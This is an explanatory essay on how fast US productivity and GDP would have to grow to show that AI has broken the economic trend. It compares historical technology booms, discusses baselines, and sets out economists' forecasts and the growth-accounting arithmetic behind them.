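# How fast would productivity and GDP have to grow to show that AI has broken the economic trend?

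## What do productivity and GDP measure, and what counts as a break from trend?

Productivity is the amount an economy produces per unit of labor, or per unit of labor and capital combined. Its growth is the main source of rising incomes over long periods, and in rich countries that growth is slow. In American private business outside farming, output per hour worked rose by an average of 2.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2025, according to *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), an annual report from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Personal computers, the internet and smartphones all spread during those years. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence will add about a percentage point to that rate, as some earlier technologies did, or push growth far above any rate on record.

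The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the first forecast its best-known name in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organizations then rearrange their work. Each stage limits how fast the change can happen, which implies growth rates within the range already recorded. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) attributes the opposing view to many heads of AI companies, who expect superintelligent systems to remove these obstacles and compress a century of progress into a few years. Growth would then depart from its familiar range. Both sides appeal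 to history. In *The Great Inflection*, a debate about explosive growth in the magazine Asterisk, one participant argues that growth has sped up before, in some cases to double digits, and so might again. The other replies that American growth stayed near 2 percent a year even as electricity, the chemical industry and the computer each transformed the material world.

Advances in AI capabilities cannot show whether AI has broken the economic trend. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, and that a new breakthrough is no reason to become more skeptical of their view. They argue that releasing a capability to users takes a day, while getting people to use it well takes years. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer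 than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. By this reasoning, a model that beat experts on every test would not contradict the forecast, but an economy growing at 10 percent a year would be very hard to reconcile with it. They also wrote that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which is a good reason to look for large departures in the growth figures as well as small ones.

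### Output, hours and capital

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. Economists take out price changes to get real GDP, and it is the growth of the real figure that they quote. GDP can grow because people work more hours or because each hour yields more. Labor productivity, which is real output divided by hours worked, captures the second of these, so that in growth rates:

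*GDP growth ≈ growth in hours worked + growth in labor productivity*

The two effects really multiply, but at ordinary rates adding them is off by only a few hundredths of a point.

GDP growth alone can be a poor guide to productivity growth. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that output growth in private nonfarm business fell from 4.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 2.8 percent in 2000–2007, while labor productivity growth rose from 2.2 to 2.7 percent. The whole decline in output growth came from hours worked, which had grown 1.7 percent a year and then almost stopped growing. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), a research letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports a similar recent pattern, in which the American economy grew by about 2.5 percent a year over three years while employment growth slowed to almost zero. AI could widen the gap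 between productivity and GDP growth further if it led firms to cut hours. If labor productivity rose 5 percent in a year while hours fell 3 percent, GDP would grow by an unremarkable 2 percent.

The most quoted labor productivity figure covers only the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and private households. That sector produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025). An extra percentage point of productivity growth there, with hours and everything else unchanged, therefore adds about three-quarters of a point to GDP growth.

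Labor productivity also rises whenever workers get more equipment, whether or not anyone has found a better way of working. A road crew that trades its shovels for an excavator digs more per hour, but somebody had to build and pay for the excavator. Economists call a rise in capital per hour worked capital deepening. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labor and capital combined, so it leaves out the gain that comes simply from having more capital. The three sources of labor productivity growth add up as follows:

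*labor productivity growth ≈ (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + improvement in workforce skills + TFP growth*

Capital's share is the part of total income that goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software and other assets. It serves as the weight on growth in capital per hour, assuming that each input earns what it contributes. If capital receives 40 percent of income, 1 percent more capital per hour should bring 0.4 percent more output per hour. The skills term covers shifts toward more educated and experienced workers, weighted by labor's share of income.

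Suppose capital's share is 40 percent and capital per hour grows 4 percent in a year because firms are building data centers and buying software. This adds 1.6 percentage points to labor productivity growth. If a better-trained workforce adds 0.4 points and TFP adds 0.5, labor productivity grows by 2.5 percent, and only a fifth of that growth comes from getting more output from the same inputs.

The difference matters for a trend because capital in this example is outgrowing output by 1.5 points a year. Unless capital goods keep getting cheaper, firms can sustain that only by investing an ever larger share of what the economy produces. Once capital per hour grows only as fast as output per hour, labor productivity growth falls by a full point to 1.5 percent (the rate *g* that solves *g* = 0.4*g* + 0.9), even though skills and TFP are still growing as before.

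The Bureau's preliminary estimate for 2025 put labor productivity growth in private nonfarm business at 2.2 percent. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in the make-up of the workforce 0.4, and TFP 0.8. (The components don't sum to 2.2 because of rounding.) In 2024, labor productivity grew 3.0 percent, and TFP accounted for half of that.

TFP is more revealing than labor productivity but less reliable. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they compute it as the growth left over after accounting for labor and capital. As the Congressional Research Service points out, every error in measuring those inputs therefore ends up in TFP. Besides technology, TFP includes economies of scale and the movement of workers and money toward better-run firms. It also rises and falls with demand. When orders pick up and a factory runs its machines for two shifts instead of one,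 TFP can rise without any new technique. The San Francisco Fed uses utilization-adjusted TFP, which corrects for how hard firms are working their existing workers and machines. In the United States, this measure has grown only modestly since 2022, while labor productivity has grown faster during a surge of investment in AI. The bank's economists interpret the gap as a sign that workers have better tools but that the economy has not yet made broader gains in efficiency.

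That reading is reasonable, but TFP and capital deepening are harder to separate than the formula suggests. If AI makes software cheaper and firms buy more of it as a result, the purchases count as capital deepening even though an advance in technology prompted them. Weak TFP growth alongside strong labor productivity growth is therefore a warning that a boom may not last, but poor evidence that AI played no part in it.

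### Annualized and year-on-year rates

A single quarter can yield two different growth rates. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), citing the preliminary official release, reported that nonfarm business productivity grew at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier.

An annualized rate is what growth would be over a year if the quarter's pace continued. Productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.9 percent higher than in the second, and four such rises in a row compound to 3.6 percent. The lower figure, 2.1 percent, comes from the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It is a year-on-year rate, which compares the third quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025. Together, the two rates imply that growth over the three preceding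 quarters averaged only about 1.6 percent at an annualized rate.

Annualizing magnifies errors as well as real changes. If statisticians overstate one quarter's output by 0.25 percent, they add a full percentage point to that quarter's annualized growth. The gap between the annualized and year-on-year rates can also be much wider than it was in 2026. For the third quarter of 2025, The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* gives an annualized rate of 4.9 percent and a year-on-year rate of 1.9 percent, both from the first official release. The annualized rate alone would have suggested a historic boom, even though the year-on-year rate was slightly below the average since 1987.

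The trend is the average growth rate that persists for years beneath the quarterly swings, so neither rate is a trend. Averaging growth over whole business cycles gives a rough estimate of the trend, because recessions and recoveries roughly cancel. By this measure, labor productivity grew 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, though the second cycle isn't over.

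### Level gains, growth steps and accelerations

A break is a lasting change in the trend. The difficulty is that a few good years can come from changes with very different futures. Take an economy whose output starts at 100 and has been growing at 2 percent a year, and let AI affect it in one of these ways:

- **A one-time gain in level.** Firms adopt a tool that makes them about 3 percent more productive, once. Growth runs at 3 percent for the three years in which the tool spreads and then returns to 2.
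- **A step up in growth.** Useful improvements keep arriving faster than they used to. Growth moves to 3 percent and stays there.
- **An acceleration.** Each round of improvement speeds up the next. Growth is 2.5 percent in the first year, 3 in the second and 3.5 in the third, and it goes on rising by half a point a year.

| Path | Output after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Growth in year 10 |
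|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 106.1 | 110.4 | 121.9 | 2% |
| Gain in level | 109.3 | 113.7 | 125.5 | 2% |
| Step up in growth | 109.3 | 115.9 | 134.4 | 3% |
| Acceleration | 109.3 | 118.8 | 158.9 | 7% |

After three years, output is 109.3 in every case where AI has had an effect. The yearly growth rates already give some sign of an acceleration, but ordinary fluctuations can easily move growth by half a point either way. By the tenth year, the economy with the level gain is 3 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and that gap will stay the same. The economy with the growth step is 10 percent larger and the one with the acceleration is 30 percent larger, and both of those gaps are still widening.

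Even a small increase in productivity growth adds up over time. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist who studies productivity, calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year and stayed there, GDP per person after a decade would be 7 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Syverson calls that substantial but hardly unprecedented.

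In practice, a level gain and a growth step differ in how long the faster growth lasts. If the step in the table ended after ten years, the economy would keep its 10 percent advantage and go back to growing at 2 percent, and historians would record a large one-time gain. Past technology booms have ended this way, after a decade or two by Syverson's estimate. "Lasting" in the definition of a break can therefore sensibly mean for most of a decade, which is long enough to outlive a business cycle, but it cannot mean permanent.

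Accelerations are harder to rule out because they can begin slowly. Growth that rose by half a percentage point a year, as in the table, would not reach 20 percent until the thirty-sixth year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of work by the economist Charles Jones, describes one reason for a slow start: the part of a complicated process that is hardest to replace limits the speed of the whole. Jones expects modest effects on growth for a decade or two even if AI advances fast. Ordinary growth in the late 2020s would therefore count against predictions of transformation within a few years, but barely against predictions of a slower acceleration.

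The size of a break matters as much as its shape. A step from 1.5 percent to 2.5 or 3 would be a real break in the American trend, and it would still suit the normal-technology view, whose own models are electricity and the internet. Only growth well above what such technologies delivered would favor the opposing view. Because growth compounds, the distance between the two is greater than the bare percentages suggest:

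| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after 10 years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 122 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 134 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 163 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 259 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 619 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

A century of growth at 2 percent a year multiplies output about sevenfold. To grow that much in ten years, an economy would have to expand by about 22 percent a year, or by almost 50 percent a year to do it in five. Progress in medicine or science need not raise GDP nearly that fast. But anyone who means the compressed century as a forecast of output is predicting growth in the bottom rows of the table, the range that economists call explosive.

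## How fast did productivity grow in earlier technology booms?

Since the Second World War, annual growth in American labor productivity has alternated between about 3 percent and about 1.5 percent. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* gives averages for nonfarm business of 2.9 percent from 1947 to 1972, 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1996, 2.9 percent for the next ten years or so, and 1.6 percent for the fifteen years through 2022.

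Older records show a similar range. *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon 2016) reports that output per hour in the whole American economy rose 1.50 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. Education and capital deepening contributed about the same amount in each era, so the difference came from TFP, which grew almost three times as fast in the middle era as in the other two.

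Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, divide most of the twentieth century into shorter periods, leaving out 1941–48. The last three columns are percentage points of labor productivity growth:

| Period | Labor productivity growth (% a year) | TFP | Capital deepening | Workforce skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 1.84 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 1909–1919 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
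| 1919–1929 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1929–1941 | 2.48 | 1.86 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 1948–1960 | 3.28 | 1.98 | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| 1960–1973 | 3.29 | 2.21 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1973–1989 | 1.51 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 1989–2000 | 2.27 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

TFP growth rose until the middle of the twentieth century and then fell. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) found the same pattern in decade averages going back to 1890, with a peak in the 1950s and growth of only 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014. Economists disagree about the exact timing. In Gordon's series, TFP growth reached almost 3.5 percent a year around 1950, according to a review of his book in Prospect. Nordhaus, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, built an alternative series from other sources and found no comparable surge during the Depression and World War II. Both series show a marked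 slowdown after 1970. In Nordhaus's, growth fell from 1.7 percent a year in 1890–1970 to 1.0 percent afterward.

No one fully understands the mid-century peak, so it can't be credited with confidence to electricity and the car. Crafts and Woltjer report that the industries built around the era's great inventions, including electricity, the combustion engine and chemicals, accounted for only 38 percent of American TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. The rest came from improvements scattered across the economy. Growth during a technology's heyday is therefore a poor measure of what the technology itself added.

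### Measuring a single technology

Economists estimate one technology's contribution to productivity growth by applying the growth formula to it alone. The capital-deepening part is the share of national income that goes to owners of the new equipment, multiplied by the growth of that equipment per worker. The TFP part is the efficiency gain in the industry that supplies the technology, multiplied by that industry's output as a share of GDP.

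Railways added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to British labor productivity growth between 1850 and 1870, according to figures in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). Railway capital per worker grew 5.9 percent a year, and multiplying that by railway profits' 2.1 percent share of GDP gives 0.12 points. Railway TFP grew 3.5 percent a year, and multiplying that by railway output's 4.0 percent share of GDP gives another 0.14. Weighting by share of GDP also explains why new technologies add little to growth at first. Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew almost 23 percent a year, but the industry was so small that its total contribution was only 0.16 points a year.

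Crafts and Woltjer bring together estimates of this kind for steam, electricity and computing, which economists call general-purpose technologies because most of the economy comes to use them. The figures are percentage points of annual labor productivity growth:

| Technology and period | Capital deepening | TFP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1830 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–1870 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
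| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1919 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, US, 1919–1929 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| The same, with gains from redesigned factories | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Electricity, US, 1929–1941 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Computing, US, 1974–1995 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Computing, US, 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Computing, US, 2004–2012 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

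### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later, steam provided British industry with no more power than water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. The early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Crafts estimates that one horsepower of steam in a textile mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Better boilers then made high pressure practical, engineers came to understand the physics of heat, and the cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

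Crafts estimates that steam, counting both railways and stationary engines, contributed 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1800–1830, 0.20 in 1830–1850 and 0.38 in 1850–1870. The major effect came about 80 years after Watt's engine. The later journal version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), dates the peak to about a hundred years after the invention. The British economy as a whole was growing slowly by later standards. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that labor productivity grew 0.2 percent a year in 1760–1800, 0.3 percent in 1800–1830 and 1.1 percent in 1830–1860.

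### Electricity

American power companies opened their first commercial generating stations in the early 1880s, but electricity's main boost to productivity came about 40 years later. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories used power.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand within reach of the shaft, and the building had to be strong enough to support it. The first factories to electrify only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, so they gained little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials more easily and use light, single-story buildings. This meant redesigning the factory, and owners had little reason to scrap old buildings that still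 worked. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a RAND paper (Sytsma 2025), uses David's account as a model for AI, in which firms have to reorganize around a technology before they get its full benefit.

Bales (2026), in *The silent wager*, a paper from the German state bank KfW, puts productivity growth in American factories below 1 percent a year in 1890–1910 and above 5 percent in the 1920s. Because factories were only one part of the economy, overall labor productivity growth rose by just half a percentage point, from 1.9 percent in the 1910s to 2.4 percent in the 1920s.

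Electricity's share of that half point depends on how one counts the gains from redesigned factories. Electrical equipment and cheaper power contributed only 0.14 points a year in the 1920s. David compared manufacturing industries and estimated how much TFP growth had sped up where the use of electric motors grew fastest. Including these wider gains, which economists call spillovers, raises electricity's contribution to 0.37 points, most of it TFP. That figure is tentative because there is no agreed method for measuring spillovers. The table doesn't include spillovers for any other technology.

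### Computing and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for years, yet productivity was growing about half as fast as it had before 1973. Economists called this the Solow paradox.

Later growth accounting explained much of the puzzle. Crafts reworked Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's estimates of computing's effect on American growth. In the reworked estimates, computers, software and telecommunications equipment contributed 0.68 points a year between 1974 and 1990, half of the 1.36 percent annual growth in labor productivity. Solow could not see this contribution in the total because growth from every other source had become so weak. A technology can contribute a lot during a slump, so an unbroken trend does not prove that a new technology has had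 no effect.

Computing's productivity boom became visible in the mid-1990s, more than 20 years after businesses began investing heavily in computing and about 35 years after the first microchips. In 1996–2001 computing contributed 1.79 percentage points of the 2.43 percent annual growth in labor productivity. Growth in computing capital per hour worked accounted for 1.02 of those points. Since owners of computing capital received 6.3 percent of income, this capital must have grown by about 16 percent a year per hour worked. Computer prices fell far faster than the price of steam power ever did, which made this growth possible. Part of that difference comes from how statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts estimates that this adds only about 0.2 points to computing's contribution. Computing raised productivity quickly by historical standards, and Crafts suggests that the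 real puzzle may be why people expected so much of it so soon.

The boom faded after about a decade. *Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon 2016) describes it as a one-time gain in the level of productivity. Between 1970 and 2005, offices replaced typewriters, paper files and card catalogs with networked computers, and shops installed bar-code scanners and reorganized their supply chains. After that, in Gordon's view, methods of work changed little, and labor productivity grew just 0.5 percent a year in the six years ending in 2015. Other economists suspect that official output figures missed some of the later gains.

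### The size of a normal boom

Syverson writes in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group that past booms in general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. A rise of 5 to 10 points, which some AI enthusiasts predict, has never occurred across a whole economy.

Syverson's range is higher than most of the totals in the table of technologies because it compares the whole economy's productivity growth during a boom with its growth in slower times, whatever the cause. American productivity growth rose by 1.4 percentage points in the mid-1990s, from 1.5 to 2.9 percent. Computing's own contribution rose by about 0.7 points, from 0.77 to 1.50, which was roughly half the acceleration. Spillovers to the firms that used computers may explain some of the rest, and so may causes unrelated to computing.

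Even the narrower estimates do not measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Without computers, firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment, which would also have raised productivity. Crafts makes this point about his own method. The evidence suggests that a general-purpose technology directly contributes between a few tenths of a point and 1.5 points of annual growth, and that an economy in the middle of a boom grows 1 to 1.5 points faster than it did before.

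The record is less clear about whether a boom shows up first in capital deepening or in TFP. Sytsma argues that building the infrastructure first raises labor productivity through capital deepening, and that TFP gains usually take longer. Steam fits this pattern, since TFP's share of its contribution grew over time. Computing fits less well, because capital deepening supplied slightly more than half of its contribution before, during and after the boom. But these estimates count only TFP gains in producing the equipment, so they can't show when the firms that bought it became more efficient.

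### Why catch-up growth is no precedent

Some countries have grown far faster than economies did during any of these booms. Japan's GDP grew by nearly 10 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and China's grew at about that rate for three decades after its market reforms began in 1978. According to Crafts and Woltjer, Japanese labor productivity rose 7.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1974, of which TFP growth contributed 4.1 percentage points. American labor productivity rose 2.7 percent a year over the same period.

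Japan's productivity could grow two and a half times as fast as that of the United States without Japan inventing new methods that much faster, because it started out much poorer and its firms could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already tested. Economists call this catch-up growth. It also includes gains that a country can make only once, such as moving workers from farms to factories. That shift and others like it added 1.4 percentage points a year to Italy's growth during its postwar boom and 0.9 points to West Germany's. In western Europe, the countries that began poorest tended to grow fastest. Growth slows as the gap closes, as it did in Japan, where labor productivity growth halved to 3.5 percent in 1974–1990.

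A frontier economy already uses the best available technology, so it can raise productivity only as fast as people invent better methods and put them to use. Catch-up growth shows that a society with proven methods to copy can build factories, train workers and reorganize firms quickly enough to raise output per hour by 7 percent a year. This is some evidence that adoption alone need not hold growth to 2 or 3 percent, but it is no evidence that people can invent better methods that fast.

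### The choice of baseline

The size of a break depends on the growth rate that one takes as normal. Recent American growth of 2.2 percent a year looks quite different against three reasonable baselines:

| Baseline growth | Where it comes from | Recent growth above baseline | Growth needed for a 1-point boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | Slow-growth periods in the Cleveland Fed's statistical model | 0.9 points | 2.3% |
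| 1.5% | Average for 2007–2019 | 0.7 points | 2.5% |
| 2.2% | Average since the Second World War | None | 3.2% |

US productivity growth is already close to that of a normal technology boom when compared with the lowest baseline, but is not unusual compared with the highest. Analysts often choose a low baseline. Bales, for example, compares growth of 2.2 percent in 2025 with an average of about 1.4 percent before generative AI.

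Gordon argues for a low baseline by leaving out 1994–2004 as a decade unlikely to be repeated. Productivity growth in the remaining years since 1970 averaged 1.38 percent a year. Gordon then subtracts 0.18 points because education levels are rising more slowly, to forecast 1.20 percent a year for 2015–2040. But leaving out the last boom makes it easier for the next one to look like a break. Using the postwar average makes it harder, because that average includes the booms of the 1950s, 1960s and 1990s. It therefore treats a regular supply of major new technologies as part of normal growth, and AI may simply be the latest of them.

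The baseline for judging what AI has added should be the growth one would expect without it. About 1.5 percent is the most defensible choice, since American productivity has grown at close to that rate for most of the time since 1973. The postwar average is better for judging whether growth has risen above its longer-run norm. With either baseline, the figures compared must cover the same part of the economy. During the 1994–2004 boom, productivity grew only 2.26 percent a year by Gordon's whole-economy measure, compared with about 2.9 percent in nonfarm business. Comparing today's nonfarm figure with Gordon's 1.38 percent, which covers the whole economy, would therefore exaggerate the change. These choices matter little for forecasts of 10 or 20 percent growth, which would be a break from any of these baselines.

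### The fastest decades on record

The fastest sustained growth in labor productivity in Crafts and Woltjer's period table is about 3.3 percent a year, from 1948 to 1973. Growth was probably a little faster in the best ten years of that period. A second set of estimates in the same paper, which uses different methods, also gives 3.3 percent a year for an earlier period, 1913–1950.

The highest recorded rate of TFP growth depends on the data series. Gordon's series shows a peak of almost 3.5 percent a year, in the decade ending in 1950. Those who doubt the wartime surge would put the peak closer to the 2.2 percent a year that Crafts and Woltjer report for 1960–1973.

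The record for growth in GDP per person is much higher, but for reasons that have little to do with technology. In the official national accounts, GDP per person grew by about 9 percent a year from 1933 to 1943. That decade began at the bottom of the Depression, when about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, and ended with factories running at full capacity for the war. Putting idle people and machines back to work can raise output very quickly, but only until they are all busy. Since the war, GDP per person has grown fastest over a ten-year period from 1958 to 1968, averaging about 3.5 percent a year.

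## What growth rate would be too fast for an ordinary technology boom?

Judging by electricity and computing, an ordinary technology boom adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That would raise American labor productivity growth from 1.5 percent a year to between 2.5 and 3 percent for a decade or two. Most economists who have estimated AI's contribution expect a smaller increase.

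### Forecasts for the next decade

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the lowest well-known forecast. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used different inputs in his formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a central estimate almost ten times as high. They also made a second estimate by assuming that AI would raise productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s or computing did in the United States around 2000.

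*Miracle or Myth?*, a study from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined evidence on how much AI speeds up particular tasks with a model of industries that buy from one another. The OECD has since raised the top of its range for the countries most exposed to AI. Cunningham (2025) lists the newer estimate alongside forecasts from Goldman Sachs and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The economist Jonathan Haskel instead used past investment in software, data and other intangible assets, according to a talk summary from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

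| Forecast | Measure | Points added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Productivity | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton | Productivity | 0.15 |
| OECD, first version | Labor productivity | 0.4–0.9 |
| OECD, 2025 version | Labor productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel, by formula | TFP | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | Labor productivity | 0.8–1.3 |
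| Haskel, United States | Labor productivity | Up to 1 |
| Goldman Sachs | Labor productivity | Just under 1.5 |

The TFP figures look too low beside the others because they leave out the investment that follows a rise in TFP. When TFP rises, new equipment becomes more profitable, so firms add capital until it has grown in proportion to output. If capital's share of income is 40 percent, each point of TFP growth eventually becomes about 1.7 points of labor productivity growth (1 ÷ 0.6). On that basis, Acemoglu's forecast implies about 0.1 points of labor productivity growth, and Aghion and Bunel's central estimate implies about 1.1.

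The forecasts range from about 0.1 to 1.5 points, and all of them describe an ordinary boom or something weaker. Even Goldman Sachs, whose ten-year forecast begins only after businesses have widely adopted AI, expects no more than a return to the growth of 1995–2004. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), who produced the OECD estimates, attribute the differences between forecasts to the choice of model and its assumptions.

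An effect at the low end would be too small to see in GDP. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for Congress, assumes wider use of generative AI in its 2026 baseline and expects AI to make American output 1 percent larger in 2036 than it would otherwise be, or 0.1 percentage points of growth a year (Fortune, 2026). Over the same decade, CBO expects the population to grow by only 0.3 percent a year, half the rate in its previous outlook. Its January 2026 forecast has GDP growing 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, as a labor force that barely grows offsets gains from AI and other sources. Its longer projection keeps growth at 1.8 percent through 2036.

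### The arithmetic behind the low estimates

Acemoglu's formula comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard result that a small change in the productivity of one activity changes GDP in proportion to that activity's share of spending. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending. If it becomes 10 percent less productive, total output falls by 2 percent.

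Improvements work the same way. If firms cut the cost of a fifth of all activity by 10 percent, they free 2 percent of the economy's resources, which can then produce about 2 percent more. For AI, this gives:

*TFP gain over ten years ≈ share of GDP in tasks where firms use AI × average cost saving in those tasks*

Acemoglu estimated that tasks AI could speed up substantially account for 19.9 percent of GDP and that firms would find AI profitable in 23 percent of those, so they would use it in tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP. AI would cut labor costs in those tasks by 27 percent. Labor makes up 57 percent of their total cost, so the overall saving would be 15.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15.4 percent gives a total TFP gain of 0.7 percent over ten years.

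Aghion and Bunel kept the 57 percent and changed the other three numbers. They put exposed tasks at 60 percent of the economy, following a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require rather than by their individual tasks. They raised the profitable share to 50 percent and the labor saving to 40 percent. The same multiplication gives 6.8 percent over ten years.

Most of the tenfold gap comes from different assumptions about how much of the economy uses AI. Aghion and Bunel assume firms use it in 30 percent of the economy, more than six times Acemoglu's figure, while their saving per task is only about 50 percent larger than his. Acemoglu's 23 percent is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from a study of computer vision and measures what was profitable at the prices of the time, so using it for a whole decade means assuming that AI won't get cheaper. The same study estimates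 that the profitable share would reach about 50 percent after ten years if computing costs kept falling 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved every year. The 0.07-point estimate is therefore better read as a forecast for AI that stays about as useful and as expensive as it was in the early 2020s.

### What AI would have to do to add 1.5 or 5 points a year

By the same formula, AI would have to save about 15 percent of all costs in the economy to add 1.5 points a year to TFP growth for ten years. Firms would have to use AI in two-thirds of all work at the savings per task that Aghion and Bunel assume, or in nearly all work at the savings Acemoglu assumes.

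To add 5 points a year to growth, AI would have to save half of all costs. If it saved 40 percent of labor costs in every task, the total saving would be only 23 percent, or 2.3 points a year. Reaching 5 points would require saving 88 percent of labor costs in every job, from surgery to roofing.

At this scale, though, the formula itself begins to fail. Hulten's theorem holds for small changes. If AI really saved half of all costs, the economy could make its old output with half its resources and use the other half to make the same again. Output would double, a gain of 100 percent instead of 50. The last two columns of the following table correct for this, assuming that whatever firms save is as useful elsewhere as it was before:

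| Extra TFP growth per year | Eventual extra labor productivity growth | Saving needed, by the simple formula | Saving needed, corrected | Corrected saving as a share of all labor costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | 0.1 points | 0.7% of all costs | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.68 points | 1.1 points | 6.8% | 6.6% | 11% |
| 0.9 points | 1.5 points | 9% | 8.6% | 15% |
| 1.5 points | 2.5 points | 15% | 13.8% | 24% |
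| 3 points | 5 points | 30% | 25.6% | 45% |
| 5 points | 8.3 points | 50% | 38.6% | 68% |

In an ordinary boom, AI might add 1.5 points to labor productivity growth. To do that, it would have to save about 15 percent of the country's labor costs within ten years, only about a third more than Aghion and Bunel expect. To add 5 points, it would have to save nearly half of all labor costs, so it would have to be much more than a tool for some office jobs.

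The correction is rough because it treats people and equipment as interchangeable. AI mostly saves labor, and the workers it frees can't produce much elsewhere without buildings and machines. Hulten's theorem also weights each task by its current share of spending, but if AI makes a task nearly free, people may spend so little on it that further improvements add little to overall productivity.

Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. It counts cheaper production of existing goods and services, but not faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest flaw in Acemoglu's paper and argues that even a modest shift toward research that relies on computing power could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out, but note that faster research could raise growth permanently, whereas automating production raises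 it only until everyone has adopted AI. This objection is strong, but it doesn't by itself imply growth outside the ordinary range. Doubling a baseline of 1.5 percent gives 3 percent, about what computing delivered.

Very broad automation could push growth much further from the trend. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider an economy in which AI cheaply performs 90 percent of tasks and firms can multiply the effort devoted to those tasks many times over. They calculate that, even with the other 10 percent of tasks limiting total output, the one-time gain would be so large that growth would be explosive unless the change took much longer than a decade. They acknowledge that the gain would be far smaller if the automated tasks were very poor substitutes for the rest. Hulten's theorem doesn't apply to an economy that changes this much, so the low estimates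 can't rule out explosive growth. Those estimates do show that AI has to take over a large part of all paid work before growth leaves the ordinary range.

### What forecasters expect if AI advances rapidly

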